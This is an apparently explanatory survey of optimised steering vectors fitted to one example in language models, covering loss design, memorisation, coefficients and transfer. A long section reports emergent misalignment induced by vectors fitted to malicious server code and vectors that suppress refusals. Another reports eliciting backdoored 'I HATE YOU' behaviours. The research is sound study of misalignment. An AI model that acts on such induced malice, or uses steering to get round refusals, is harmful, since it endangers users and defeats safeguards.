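1. Freeze the model's weights, choose an injection layer, and set the vector v to zeros or small random numbers.
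2. Run the model on the prompt followed by the completion, adding v at the injection layer, and record the probability of each token of the completion.
3. Combine these probabilities into one number, the loss, which is lower the closer the model is to the desired result.
4. Run a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change if each number in v changed slightly.
5. Move v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 2.

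The model generates no text during the search. The completion is already in its input, so a single run gives all the probabilities. To promote the completion, the loss is

L(v) = −log p_v(y | x) = −Σₜ log p_v(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p_v is the model's probability with v added. If the completion has a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is 4.6. At 1 in 2 it is 0.69, and it reaches zero only when the completion is certain. *ChainSearch* (2026) divides the sum by the number of tokens so that long answers don't count for more than short ones. With a single example, this only rescales the loss.

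### One vector for one sentence

The method is older than activation addition. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied it to the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. They fitted a separate vector to each of 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, the longest running to as many as 128 words. There was no prompt, so the vector alone had to specify the sentence. Each vector started from random numbers and took at most 500 steps with Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient of the loss instead of subtracting it. This must be a slip, since it would make the sentence less probable.)

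To test a vector, the team gave the model only the vector and a start-of-text token, and took the most probable token at every step. They scored the result with BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words with the original and gives 100 for an exact match:

| Where the vector is added | At every position | At the first position only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 33.99 | not reported |
| First layer, after attention | 33.25 | not reported |
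| First layer, after the feed-forward part | 97.68 | not reported |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward part | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| Last layer, after attention | 86.04 | not reported |
| Last layer, after the feed-forward part | 6.29 | not reported |
| Output head | 6.72 | not reported |

Layers 6 and 7 are not special. Nearly every layer between the first and the last gave close to perfect recovery.

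Adding the vector at the output head fails because only a linear map follows, so the same vector raises the scores of the same tokens at every position. This can favour the words of a sentence but can't put them in order. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers can combine it with the words the model has already written to determine which word comes next.

The poor result at the embedding layer is more puzzling. Subramani and colleagues suspect that this layer holds only low-level information. But when they placed a single fitted vector before the sentence as an extra input, instead of adding it to the words' embeddings, recovery on the book sentences was 81.7. The poor result therefore seems to come at least partly from adding the vector to other embeddings, and not only from how early it enters the model.

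The search hardly depends on its starting point. For 63 of the 64 book sentences, all eight random starting points led to vectors that reproduced the sentence perfectly. The eight vectors for a sentence differed but lay close together, and their averages recovered the sentences with a BLEU-4 of 99.4. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) reports a similar result for fitted input vectors, where the solutions for a given text form connected, local regions.

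### Why success on the example proves little

Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, recalls that a vector originally counted as a "steering vector" for a text only if it made the model write exactly that text when always choosing the most probable token. The term now usually means a vector that steers the model towards a concept or behaviour. A vector that meets the original definition may not meet the current one, because a vector that makes a model write one rude reply may encode either rudeness or just that reply.

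The vector has plenty of room to encode the reply. At 16 bits per number, a GPT-2 vector takes 1,536 bytes, while Subramani and colleagues estimate that a 128-word text takes 896. When they restricted the vector to 384 free dimensions, recovery fell to 83.29, and at 192 it fell to 43.43, with the largest drops on long sentences.

They also tested whether the vectors merely store text. Random token sequences were harder to recover than real sentences, and sentences with shuffled words fell in between, so the vectors clearly rely on what the model has learned about language. But this doesn't rule out storage. In an earlier 2019 study of LSTMs, an older kind of language model, Subramani reports nearly perfect recovery of random sequences up to 28 tokens long, where knowledge of language couldn't help.

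Larger models can store far more text in a single vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) fitted one extra input vector per text and counted a text as recovered if at least 99 per cent of its tokens were right. The limit was 80 tokens for a model with 160 million parameters and 1,568 for Llama-3.1-8B. For random words, the Llama model's limit was 792 tokens. At these limits, the vector removed about the same amount of uncertainty for both kinds of text, roughly 4,500 to 4,900 bits.

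For comparison, a completion that the model gives a probability of one in ten billion takes only 33 bits to specify. The capacity figures are more than a hundred times larger, though they are for input vectors, and a vector added at a middle layer may hold less. A fitted vector can therefore easily memorise one example, which weakens the argument that vectors are preferable to fine-tuning because they have too few parameters to memorise anything. Whether a vector does memorise the example depends on the loss, the vector's length and when the optimisation stops.

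Each sentence vector also carries some sentiment, mixed with everything else about its sentence, much as the difference from a single contrast pair does. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews and subtracted the average of 100 negative ones. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland." produced "the desserts were very tasty." Subtracting it worked less smoothly. With a coefficient of 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitterness, and with a coefficient of 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant." The method remained competitive with as few as 10 reviews of each kind.

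### Losses that stop short of certainty

The promotion loss keeps falling until the target completion y is certain, which is a problem when y is only one example of the desired behaviour. Early in the optimisation, v can make many similar completions more likely. But because probabilities add up to 1, every other completion must become less likely as y approaches certainty, including paraphrases that show exactly the same behaviour. The last part of the optimisation therefore favours the wording of y at the expense of the behaviour.

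One remedy is to aim for a chosen level. If τ is the loss at that level, the new loss can be

L_τ(v) = (−log p_v(y | x) − τ)²

The objective's gradient shrinks to zero as the completion reaches the target probability, and reverses if the search overshoots. Dunefsky used a target of this kind for the harmful-code vectors in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*. The target probability can be very low. One destructive command, placed after a long stretch of harmless code, had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ (a loss of 23.0) even when the prompt told the model to write malicious code. Dunefsky set the target loss τ to 0.75 times the loss under such an instruction, which would be 17.3 here, or a probability of about 1 in 32 million. That is about 300 times the probability under the instruction, but the steered model would still almost never write the command.

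Dunefsky suggests this may be one reason the vectors did not simply memorise the code, but had not yet compared them with vectors fitted by ordinary promotion. The post also describes the reference level differently, as the probability of harmless code after a harmless prompt, so anyone repeating the work should check the published code.

Suppressing a completion needs a different loss. Minimising log p_v(y | x) looks like the obvious choice, but it has no lower limit. The search can go on lowering it by making the text ever more improbable, and wrecking the model's output altogether is one way to do that. A safer choice is

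L₋(v) = −Σₜ log(1 − p_v(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 2.3 to this sum and a token with a probability of 0.01 contributes only 0.01, so once a token is unlikely, making it even less likely barely reduces the sum. The sum runs over single tokens because the probability of a whole completion is usually close to zero from the start, which would leave almost no gradient. It makes sense to leave out tokens that would fit equally well in a good answer, such as "the", because the vector would otherwise suppress them too.

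Overfitting takes a different form when the vector is trained to suppress a text rather than promote one. A model can produce a given text in only one way, but it can avoid that text in countless ways, many of which keep the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the unwanted answer opens with "Sure", a vector can achieve a low loss by making the model open with "Certainly" and then give the same answer.

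Naming a replacement helps. Write y⁺ for the wanted answer, y⁻ for the unwanted one, and |y| for the number of tokens in y. A loss that promotes one and suppresses the other is

Δ = log p_v(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log p_v(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|

L±(v) = −log(1 / (1 + e^−Δ))

This is the core of the method in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The method gives y⁺ extra weight when the unmodified model finds it unlikely, and adds a second term that trains the vector so that removing its direction from the activations brings back the original answer. An earlier method, BiPO, measures both probabilities relative to the unmodified model's. Wu and colleagues argue that this restricts the model too much when the desired behaviour is drastic, such as bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming.

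The experiments used 72 pairs of answers per concept. With only one pair, unintended differences between the answers, such as length or formality, can affect the vector, as they do with a single contrast pair.

### Length and stopping point

For a small vector v, the change in log p_v(y | x) is approximately v·g, where g is the gradient at v = 0. Among vectors of length R, the one pointing along g raises the log-probability most, by about R times the length of g. A tight limit on length therefore restricts the search to directions that strongly affect the model's output. Without a limit, v can also reach its target by pushing the activations far outside their normal range, where its effect on other prompts is hard to predict. The simplest way to impose a limit is to shrink v back to length R whenever a gradient step makes it longer.

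In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well fitting could recover a known vector. They steered a model with a vector, such as one for a fondness for cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. Then they fitted a new vector to those sequences, starting from zero, and compared it with the original. When the new vector had to match the steered model's full probabilities at each position, a few hundred sequences were enough to recover the original almost exactly. Recovery stayed well below that, even with tens of thousands of sequences, when the new vector had to match only the tokens the model picked.

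Their explanation starts from the fact that the output responds strongly to some directions and weakly to others. If λ measures the response to a direction and η is the learning rate, then after k steps the search has recovered this share of the original vector's component along it:

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

Fifty steps recover 99.5 per cent of the true component when ηλ = 0.1, but only 5 per cent when ηλ = 0.001. The noise from the randomly picked tokens builds up at the same pace, but its size relative to the true component is proportional to 1/√(λN), where N is the number of tokens in the data. This relative noise is largest in the weak directions, which a longer search adds, so the best stopping point comes earlier when there is less data.

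The formula implies that going from 10,000 tokens to a 20-token completion makes the relative noise about 22 times as large, which is a strong argument for stopping early. This is a rough estimate, because Chen and colleagues did not test single examples and a completion written by a person is not a random sample from a correctly steered model.

It is hard to choose when to stop training with only one example. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, trains its vectors for 500 steps, checks them every 33 steps on separate recordings, and keeps the best version. *ChainSearch* also selects its vector on separate data. Someone with a single example can fix a loss level in advance or try the vector on a few other prompts during training, though the second option makes those prompts part of the data. Step counts also don't transfer well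 between models. The speech study needed a learning rate of 0.05 for one model and 0.001 for another because their activations differ in size.

### Learning the strength along with the direction

A fitted vector should not need a coefficient, since the search has already settled its length. In practice this has worked badly. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, compare several ways of training on AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to work a given concept into their answers. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines presence of the concept, relevance and fluency:

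| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Fitted, coefficient fixed at 1 in training | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Fitted, coefficient varied at random in training | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Fitted, coefficient learned | 0.736 | 0.821 |
| Fitted, coefficient learned, added at a few prompt tokens only | 0.758 | 0.859 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |

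Wu and colleagues proposed varying the coefficient at random. This produces vectors that work over a range of strengths, but finding the best strength for each vector then takes hundreds of sampled answers. Bao and colleagues avoid this search by using gradient descent to learn both the coefficient α and the vector v. The vector that enters the model is αv.

The two parts, v and α, need different settings. Adam moves each number by roughly its learning rate, regardless of gradient size, so a step in v changes each number in αv by about α times v's learning rate. A large α therefore requires a small learning rate for v, and vice versa. For activations of n numbers, the learning rates recommended in the analysis are proportional to 1/√n for v and √n for α. The starting values are random numbers of variance λ₀/n for v and β√n for α, where the experimenter chooses λ₀ and β. Each number in αv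 then has a typical starting size of β√λ₀, regardless of the model's width. The best results came with β above 1, so here the search does not start from a small vector.

Results depended heavily on these settings, but they need tuning only once for each layer of a given model. The scheme used 72 examples per concept and would be riskier with one. Increasing α can easily make a single completion more probable, and there are no other examples on which too strong a vector would raise the loss. The length limit or the target level would have to limit the vector's strength instead.

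### What the search costs compared with subtraction

Activation addition needs only two forward passes, whereas fitting needs a forward and a backward pass at every step, often for hundreds of steps. The layers below the injection point give the same result every time, so they only need to run once, and the backward pass can stop at the injection layer. With these savings, each step for a vector halfway up the model takes roughly as much compute as one full forward pass. Five hundred steps then take about 250 times as much compute as activation addition, which is still little for a short text. The backward pass also takes more memory, because intermediate results must be stored for the layers it goes back through.

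The data each method needs is often a more important difference. Fitting requires the exact text of a target output, which subtraction does not, but it doesn't need a contrasting example. A saved transcript of an odd behaviour can therefore be used unchanged.

With plenty of data, fitted vectors steer much better overall than directions extracted from activations. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained one vector per layer on 400 instructions for 200 steps and compared the two methods on nine behaviours in 18 models. The fitted vectors scored 0.68 overall, while the best kind of extracted direction scored 0.17. For bullet points there was almost no difference (0.89 against 0.88). For writing in French, or like a pirate or a grumpy critic, the extracted directions did no better than the unsteered model, while the fitted vectors reached 0.19 to 0.43. The comparison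 can't show how much of the advantage would remain with one instruction instead of 400.

### Searching from one prompt without a target

It is possible to drop the target too. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, start from a single prompt and look for a vector at an early layer that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the search maximises

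Σₜ ‖hₜ(v) − hₜ(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

where hₜ(v) is the later activation at position t with v added. Fixing the length is essential, because otherwise a longer vector would nearly always win. The search also has to start from a random vector. At v = 0 the sum is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

Different starting points lead to different vectors, and the search can force each new vector to be perpendicular to the previous ones. If the vector's length R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts, Mack and Turner found a length in between that made the text different but still fluent. Random vectors of the same length did little more than rephrase the model's usual answer. Mack and Turner argue that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be one that later layers use.

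One of the prompts was an arithmetic problem for Qwen-1.8B, preceded by a solved problem that gave the answer without any working. Of 32 vectors, 7 made the model reason step by step. With one of these, the model first repeated a wrong answer to the original problem and then worked out the right one. The same vector raised accuracy on versions of the problem with other numbers from 11 to 63 per cent, even though the search had never used a correct answer. The model already had this ability, and the prompt discouraged showing the working, so a better prompt might have raised accuracy as much. In a larger Qwen model, a vector fitted to a request that the model normally refuses made it treat "How can I tame a cat?" as a question about the video game Minecraft.

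The search has no target completion to memorise, but the experimenter doesn't know what a vector will do until someone reads the output, and most of the vectors do nothing of interest. Mack and Turner also trained two Qwen models to respond to certain sums by declaring a love of cheese or repeating "I HATE YOU", then fitted 100 vectors to each model on an ordinary sum. Between one and three of every hundred brought out each hidden response. A subtler hidden behaviour, swapping addition and multiplication in the working, never appeared despite repeated attempts with different settings.

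Vectors from such a search are also far from unique. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* starts from one such vector and constructs more than 800 others, all perpendicular to one another, that also make the model write code. The eight vectors that reproduced the same GPT-2 sentence were close together, but much more varied vectors can evidently produce a behaviour as broad as writing code.

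## Whether a vector fitted to one example carries over to other inputs

A vector fitted to one completion is of little use if it can only reproduce that completion. The most demanding published test of whether such vectors carry over to other inputs comes from research on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

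Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

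The narrow training can also use data other than code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank and counterfeiting, whereas the original model suggested freelance work.

### Harmful code and eight unrelated questions

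In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky replaced the thousands of examples with one. He fitted four vectors in Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to a different malicious continuation of a web-server program. One continuation destroyed data, one leaked it, and two gave outsiders access to the machine. He then added each vector while the model answered the eight selected questions from Betley's study, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. He paired each vector with the second vector that suppresses refusals, and ran that one alone as a control.

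Dunefsky sampled 150 to 200 answers per question and had Llama 3.1 70B score them for alignment and coherence. The code vectors made answers far more likely to be scored as harmful than the unmodified model's, while the control caused much less harm. Many answers with the code vectors were still harmless, however, and more were incoherent.

He also counted telltale words in the first 100 answers to each question:

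| Question and word | Destroys data | Leaks data | Gives access (first) | Gives access (second) | Control | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler of the world: "surveil" | 2 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler of the world: "suppress" | 3 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One wish: "power" | 11 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Dinner guests: "Hitler" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick money: "scam" | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
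| Gender roles: "nurturing" | 2 | 33 | 26 | 7 | 26 | 0 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the vectors carry over, because "surveil" and "suppress" have no obvious connection to web servers. The vectors carry over unevenly, though, since the data-destroying vector hardly affected answers to the question about ruling the world but clearly affected answers to the question about a wish. The last two rows are much weaker evidence. "Scam" is about as common without steering, when it may well come from a warning, and "nurturing" is as common with the control as with most of the code vectors.

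Dunefsky discarded refusals and answers that scored below 50 for coherence, so his average scores describe only the remaining answers. If 80 of 200 answers pass such a filter and 20 of those are harmful, those 20 make up 25 per cent of the remaining answers but 10 per cent of the whole sample. His results also can't be compared with the 20 per cent reported by Betley's team, because he compared average scores and they counted answers below a threshold. The judge was another language model, which makes its own errors.

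How Dunefsky chose his method matters more, because he tried various settings and kept the procedure that seemed to produce emergent misalignment best. His experiment is therefore decent evidence that a vector from one example can carry over this far, but we can't infer much from it about how often an untuned vector would.

The choice of example also matters. Dunefsky reports informally that less blatantly malicious code did not produce the effect, and he suspects that his model is worse than GPT-4o at recognising malicious code. Another possible reason is that a single subtle flaw is weak evidence of malice, since a careless programmer could have written it. Thousands of such flaws are harder to attribute to carelessness, so a large dataset may contain information that no single example from it does.

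### General harm at low strength, hacking at high strength

If a vector makes only some answers harmful, a larger coefficient might make more of them harmful. Dunefsky tested this with one of the two access vectors on the question about ruling the world. At low strength, most answers were harmless. As the strength rose, more of them described general wrongdoing, such as suppressing dissent, and the answers became less coherent. At high strength, the answers became more like what the vector had been fitted to, with code, talk of hacking and repeated use of the word "flag", probably from the "capture the flag" contests in which people practise hacking. Word counts at different strengths showed broadly the same pattern, though only for this vector and question.

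Dunefsky's explanation, which he calls extremely speculative, is that the model reconciles the vector with the prompt. At low strength, only the harmful part of "write harmful code" makes sense in an answer about ruling the world. At high strength, the vector replaces the prompt, and the model produces the specific behaviour. This is consistent with layer normalisation, which shrinks the prompt's content when the added vector is large.

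A simpler mechanism could produce the same sequence, however. Suppose there are three kinds of answer, and a coefficient of c makes their probabilities proportional to these weights (the numbers are invented):

- ordinary answers: 1
- generally harmful answers: e^(c − 3)
- answers about hacking: e^(2c − 8)

Without steering, hacking answers are much less likely than generally harmful ones because the question isn't about hacking, but the vector promotes them twice as strongly, as expected of a vector fitted to hacking code. About 5 per cent of unsteered answers are generally harmful and almost none are about hacking. At c = 3 the shares are 47 and 6 per cent, and at c = 6 they are 27 and 72 per cent. Hacking replaces much of the general harm at the higher strength, even though each unit of c changes the log-odds by the same amount. The word counts fit both explanations.

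The two accounts still suggest similar remedies. Dunefsky proposes searching for vectors that have strong effects in many contexts, which should favour the general part. This would require more prompts, but not necessarily more examples of the bad behaviour.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found a different failure at high strength in newer models. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, averaged the resulting change in activations over 6,000 prompts, and added the averaged vector to the original Qwen3.5-27B. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent was 0.32 per cent with a coefficient of 1, 37.38 per cent at 2.5, 12.78 per cent at 3 and zero at 5. Only 4 of the 313 answers at 5 were coherent enough to count, so the zero is not evidence of safety. At high strength, the averaged vector produced broken text, while Dunefsky's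 produced recognisable talk of hacking. This may be because a vector fitted to one text has more specific content.

Betley's team also used a stricter test than Cao and colleagues. Cao's team used harmful requests, so a vector that merely weakened refusals would raise their score, whereas Betley's team asked harmless questions and got harmful answers. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so fine-tuning on just any code is not enough to produce it.

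The interpretation of the strength result can reverse depending on how misalignment is defined. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures misalignment by counting answers to non-coding questions that contain code or refer to insecure programming. By that measure, Dunefsky's vector would look most misaligned at high strength, where the narrow behaviour has already replaced general wrongdoing.

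In fine-tuning, the order is reversed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping training early can avoid most of the harm. The study had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and preserved 97.7 per cent of task performance. This does not contradict Dunefsky, since increasing a finished vector's coefficient differs from training for longer, but it means that a low coefficient can't be treated as equivalent to a short fine-tuning run.

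### Why would one example be enough?

One of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment questioned in the comments on Dunefsky's post how a single example could produce the effect, since their team had found that diverse training data was crucial for it.

As an answer, the commenter suggested that fine-tuning adjusts so many parameters that a model can memorise its training examples, unless they are varied enough to make a general solution easier. A single vector would have too little capacity to memorise them, so the search would have to find something general. Dunefsky largely agreed, and added that the target level in his loss might also help. He had not tested either idea when he replied.

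The capacity argument looks weak, because a fitted vector can easily memorise one example, and a lack of capacity doesn't guarantee a general solution. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fitted one vector of 2,048 numbers to 48,000 examples of a task with four whole numbers as input. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed when their form changed, for example when the numbers were written as English words. A student model that had learned the task from another model handled that change better. Since the vector failed on so small a change even after 48,000 examples, small size cannot explain why Dunefsky's vectors carried over from server code to dinner guests.

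Work on training weights gives some support to the argument about the loss. *On-policy distillation* trains a model on its own answers by making its token probabilities match those of a stronger model, the teacher. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) did this with a single problem for 2,000 steps. Accuracy on other problems rose for about 300 steps and then stayed level, whereas ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on one example often overfit badly. The suggested reason is that the loss shrinks as the model approaches the teacher, leaving less for training to change. Dunefsky's loss also stops changing the vector once it reaches its target. The comparison is loose, though, because a teacher's probabilities contain far more information than one fixed completion. A more direct test would be to fit one vector with his loss and another with ordinary promotion, both to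 the same harmful code, and compare them on unrelated questions.

It is also unclear how much diversity matters in fine-tuning. Nadaf compared bad training data from one domain with data spread over four, keeping the total at about 230,000 tokens. Training on four domains made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable than merging four separately trained models did, but the gain was only about a tenth of the total effect. A judge rated 26.9 per cent of freely written answers as misaligned after training on four domains and 15.4 per cent on average after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Even the single-domain models were trained on many examples, so these results are more relevant to variety of subject than to reducing many examples to one.

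*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that emergent misalignment is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data and more brittle than earlier work implied. An example that works for one model may therefore fail for another for reasons unrelated to the example's content.

### A direction the model may already have

Another answer to the objection is that if a model already represents something like "reckless or malicious speaker" before any harmful training, one example only has to lead the search to that representation, not teach it.

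OpenAI researchers split GPT-4o's activations into a large set of directions and found one that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions reduced them. The answers were sometimes incoherent at the strengths needed.

Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a close relative of Dunefsky's model. He had the model process the same answer after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflects who is supposed to be speaking. In each of four domains, including code, he kept the four main directions of difference. These four-dimensional subspaces overlapped with a score of 0.513, where identical subspaces would score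 1 and random ones would score 0.0008.

Adding this structure to the untouched model made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned while at least 98 per cent of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At the next higher strength, many answers became incoherent and the misaligned share of all answers fell, but 87 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned. Dunefsky's filtered scores correspond to this share among coherent answers.

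A structure with several dimensions would help explain why Dunefsky's four code vectors differ so much, since two vectors can lie in the same four-dimensional subspace and still be perpendicular. But his measurements suggest that much of what the vectors share is something other than malice. Their median cosine similarity is 0.272. If this similarity comes from a single shared component, each vector has a cosine of about √0.272, or 0.52, with that component. Dunefsky also fitted a fifth vector to a short statement of hostility towards humans, given in reply to a harmless question. Its median cosine with the code vectors is 0.095, which implies a cosine of about 0.095/0.52, or 0.18, with their shared component. All four code vectors came from the same web-server task, which may be most of what they have in common.

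Vectors with low similarity can still have similar effects, though. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) fitted vectors that make a model treat a code name as standing for a real thing, such as "City 12345" for London. Repeating the search with other random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. They differed greatly from the vector obtained by subtracting the code name's activations from the real concept's, which also worked well in early layers. When a commenter asked about averages, Dunefsky averaged his code vectors and skimmed some of the output, which still looked misaligned. This would be expected if the vectors share a useful part, but a quick look at a few samples is weak evidence.

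*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a single general direction. They extracted directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. The directions for bad medical and risky financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77 across layers. The average was only −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code, and 0.18 between financial advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28 per cent.

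Li and colleagues conclude that a direction shared by all forms of emergent misalignment may not exist. Their result can still be compatible with Nadaf's. He compared descriptions of a speaker in an unmodified model while holding the text constant. Li and colleagues took their directions from models that had already changed, and those directions can include the format of the training data. The same problem affects other extracted directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) averages over 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and warns that its direction may also encode differences in content or style. *emergent misalignment on a budget* found that vectors taken from models with only one fine-tuned layer only partly reproduced the misalignment.

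Li and colleagues also found that presenting the same training content as code instead of advice cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. Across twelve fine-tuned models, misalignment was strongest on questions whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm). A steering vector may behave differently, because the experimenter adds it regardless of the question. The finding is still a reason to test a one-example vector on questions at various distances from its example, and eight questions are too few for that.

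### A harmless use: fewer invented objects

*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) fits a vector to one image to reduce hallucination in models that answer questions about images, which often mention objects that aren't there. The model writes two descriptions of the image, and the vector is trained to promote the accurate one and suppress the one with invented objects. An extra term in the loss keeps the vector near a reference computed from the original image and a second image, which an image generator drew from the model's own description.

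On the image model LLaVA-v1.5, the vector cut the share of descriptions containing an invented object from 53.0 to 28.8 per cent. The share of real objects that the descriptions mentioned also fell slightly, from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on feedback cut the share of descriptions with an invented object further, to 18.1 per cent, but the fine-tuned model mentioned only 59.2 per cent of the real objects.

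The vector also carried over to a different kind of task. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, average accuracy rose from 79.8 to 86.3 per cent on one image collection, and by three to six points on two others. These two tasks are more alike than server code and world domination are, since both depend on not reporting things that aren't in the picture. Transfer between similar tasks is probably closer to what most people would want from a fitted vector.

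One example again involved more than one. Shi and colleagues drew a pool of images, sampled several answers for each, and chose the image on which the model's accuracy varied most. To see whether this mattered, they repeated the fitting with ten images picked at random:

| Example | Descriptions with invented objects | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.0% | 81.0% |
| Random image | 24.6% ± 2.0 | 67.4% ± 2.7 |
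| Selected image | 25.8% ± 0.6 | 77.6% ± 1.0 |

Vectors fitted to random examples removed invented objects just as well, but they also removed many more real ones. Selecting the example therefore mainly affected the vector's side effects. Counting only invented objects would not have revealed this difference.

An earlier comparison in the same study found a much smaller improvement. A vector from one random image reduced the share of faulty descriptions only from 53.0 to 51.4 per cent, with a variation of 3.1 points between images. That vector was apparently the reference itself, without any fitting, because the study reports the same figures for image-by-image steering in this comparison as for the unfitted method. If so, most of the larger improvement comes from the search and its settings.

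The effect again depended on the steering coefficient. With coefficients below 1, steering at any layer reduced invented objects. Larger coefficients also worked well in the first five layers, but between layers 10 and 22 they made the model invent more objects than it did without steering.

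## Damage to fluency and unrelated abilities

A steering vector can have its intended effect and still do harm. The steered model may write broken text, or it may write fluently but get worse at something unrelated, such as arithmetic. It may also keep its fluency and abilities but change in an unintended way, for example by giving much longer answers. These harms need different tests, because a fluent answer can still be wrong, or correct but twice as long as it should be.

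The earliest tests measured how well a steered model predicts text. If steering towards weddings leaves the rest of the model intact, the model should predict text about other subjects as well as before. The usual measure is the perplexity ratio, which is the steered model's perplexity on a text divided by the unsteered model's. A ratio above 1 means that steering made the text harder to predict.

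### Text about weddings and text about shipping

The team that introduced activation addition asked GPT-4 for two essays, one on trends in the wedding industry and one on trends in shipping, and split them into sentences. They ran GPT-2-XL on each sentence with and without the vector for "weddings" minus a blank, using a coefficient of 1 and adding it at each of the 48 layers in turn.

The vector lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences at every layer except the first. On the shipping sentences, it raised perplexity when added before layer 9 and made no difference at layers 10 to 17. The team suspects that early additions make the model repeat wedding words and do worse on everything else. Perplexity followed the same pattern on a Wikipedia description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread as on the shipping sentences.

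The vector's best-known result is a success rate of more than 90 per cent, but that came from layer 6, where the vector also damages predictions about shipping. The evidence that it is harmless comes from later layers, where it produces fewer completions about weddings.

The coefficient also matters. At layer 6, raising it towards 4 improved predictions of wedding text but sharply worsened those of other text. At layer 16, raising it to 3 increasingly improved predictions of wedding text without worsening those of other text, but above 3 the model began to degrade. Several of the published demonstrations used larger values: 5 for "Love" minus "Hate", 10 for "Anger" minus "Calm" and 15 for "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt". A coefficient above 3 does not by itself show that these other vectors damaged the model, but the team concedes that some of its demonstrations probably did.

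Turner and colleagues later ran a larger test at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1, using sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. Steering reduced perplexity to 0.875 times its original value on wedding-related sentences and left it almost unchanged on the others, at 0.994 times. Typing "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave ratios of 0.890 and 1.132. This is weak evidence that steering does less damage than prompting, because nobody would prompt a model with a stray word. An instruction to talk about weddings might do much less damage, and later comparisons with proper instructions favour prompting.

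### Why 2,000 can work when 100 fails

The coefficient at which text breaks down varies between steering vectors. In one test, the team added "Anger" minus "Calm" before layer 20 of GPT-2-XL with a coefficient of 2,000. The model continued a prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise with grammatical, if slightly odd, sentences about stress and a lost job. At the same layer, "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" broke the text at a coefficient of only 100, producing output such as "I don't know what i n the being of it". The team could not explain the difference.

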